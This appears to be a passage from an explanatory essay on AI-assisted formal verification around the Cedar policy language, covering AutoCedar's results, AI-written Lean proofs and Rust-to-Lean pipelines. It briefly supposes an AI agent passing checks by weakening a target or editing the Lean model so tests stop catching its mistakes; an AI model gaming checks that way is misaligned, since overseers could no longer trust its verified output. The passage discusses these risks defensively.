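AI can now write access policies, and Cedar's tools can check much of what it writes. Cedar's symbolic compiler turns two sets of policies into a logical formula, and a solver then looks for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't. If there is no such request, the two sets are equivalent. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses this comparison in a loop. It first sets a formal target based on reviewed documents, then has a model write the policy. When the policy fails a check, the model receives the failure, with an example request if there is one, and tries again. The model can't change the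 target, so it can't pass the check by weakening it.

On 200 test cases, 89.0% of the resulting policies were equivalent to a correct reference policy, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote policies directly. The gap was much wider on requests based on documents from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar could express 85.4% of these requests and decided 99.3% of those correctly, so it got about 85% right overall, compared with about 35% for direct generation. Even with the loop, 22 of the 200 policies differed from what the reference required. That is far too many for access to medical records, so a person would still have to look at example requests and confirm who gets access.

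The evidence on proofs is promising but mixed. Syme (2026) reports in *Lean Squad* that AI agents produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three codebases with almost no human work, and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are the better evidence, because the number of theorems, like the number of Philipp's proof obligations, is a poor measure of how much they cover. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification expert found that Claude Code could finish many complex proof steps alone but still needed the expert to manage the overall project.

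Other specialists are more doubtful. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, published a small experiment in which an expert in formal proofs tried to write only specifications and leave all the code to a language model. The author found the AI-written proofs very promising but wasn't convinced that this was a good or efficient way to program. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, writes that verified code is still so expensive that companies rarely use it in production.

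There seems to be no public account of whether Cedar's developers now use AI for their own code or proofs. *Lean*, a 2026 slide deck by Lean's creator, describes the same nightly tests and release rule as before. AI-written Rust wouldn't require a different process, since the tests compare the code's behaviour with the Lean model's regardless of who wrote it. But if an agent could also edit the model, it could copy its own mistake there, and the tests would no longer detect it. A person should approve every change to the model and to the statements of the theorems. The proofs need less human attention because Lean checks them.

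The reason for having two versions may also be getting weaker. In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues named Aeneas among the tools that weren't yet good enough to prove Cedar's Rust code correct. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero used Aeneas and similar tools to translate production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI provers helped to prove it correct. All three work for a company that specialises in verification, and cryptographic routines are narrower than a policy engine with parsers and error messages. If the method extends to programs like Cedar, a proof could replace the comparison on random inputs and would catch mistakes like the one in the `in` operator. The developers would still need the Lean model as the specification. It is also the version that a person can realistically read in full, because it is about a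 ninth as long as the Rust code.
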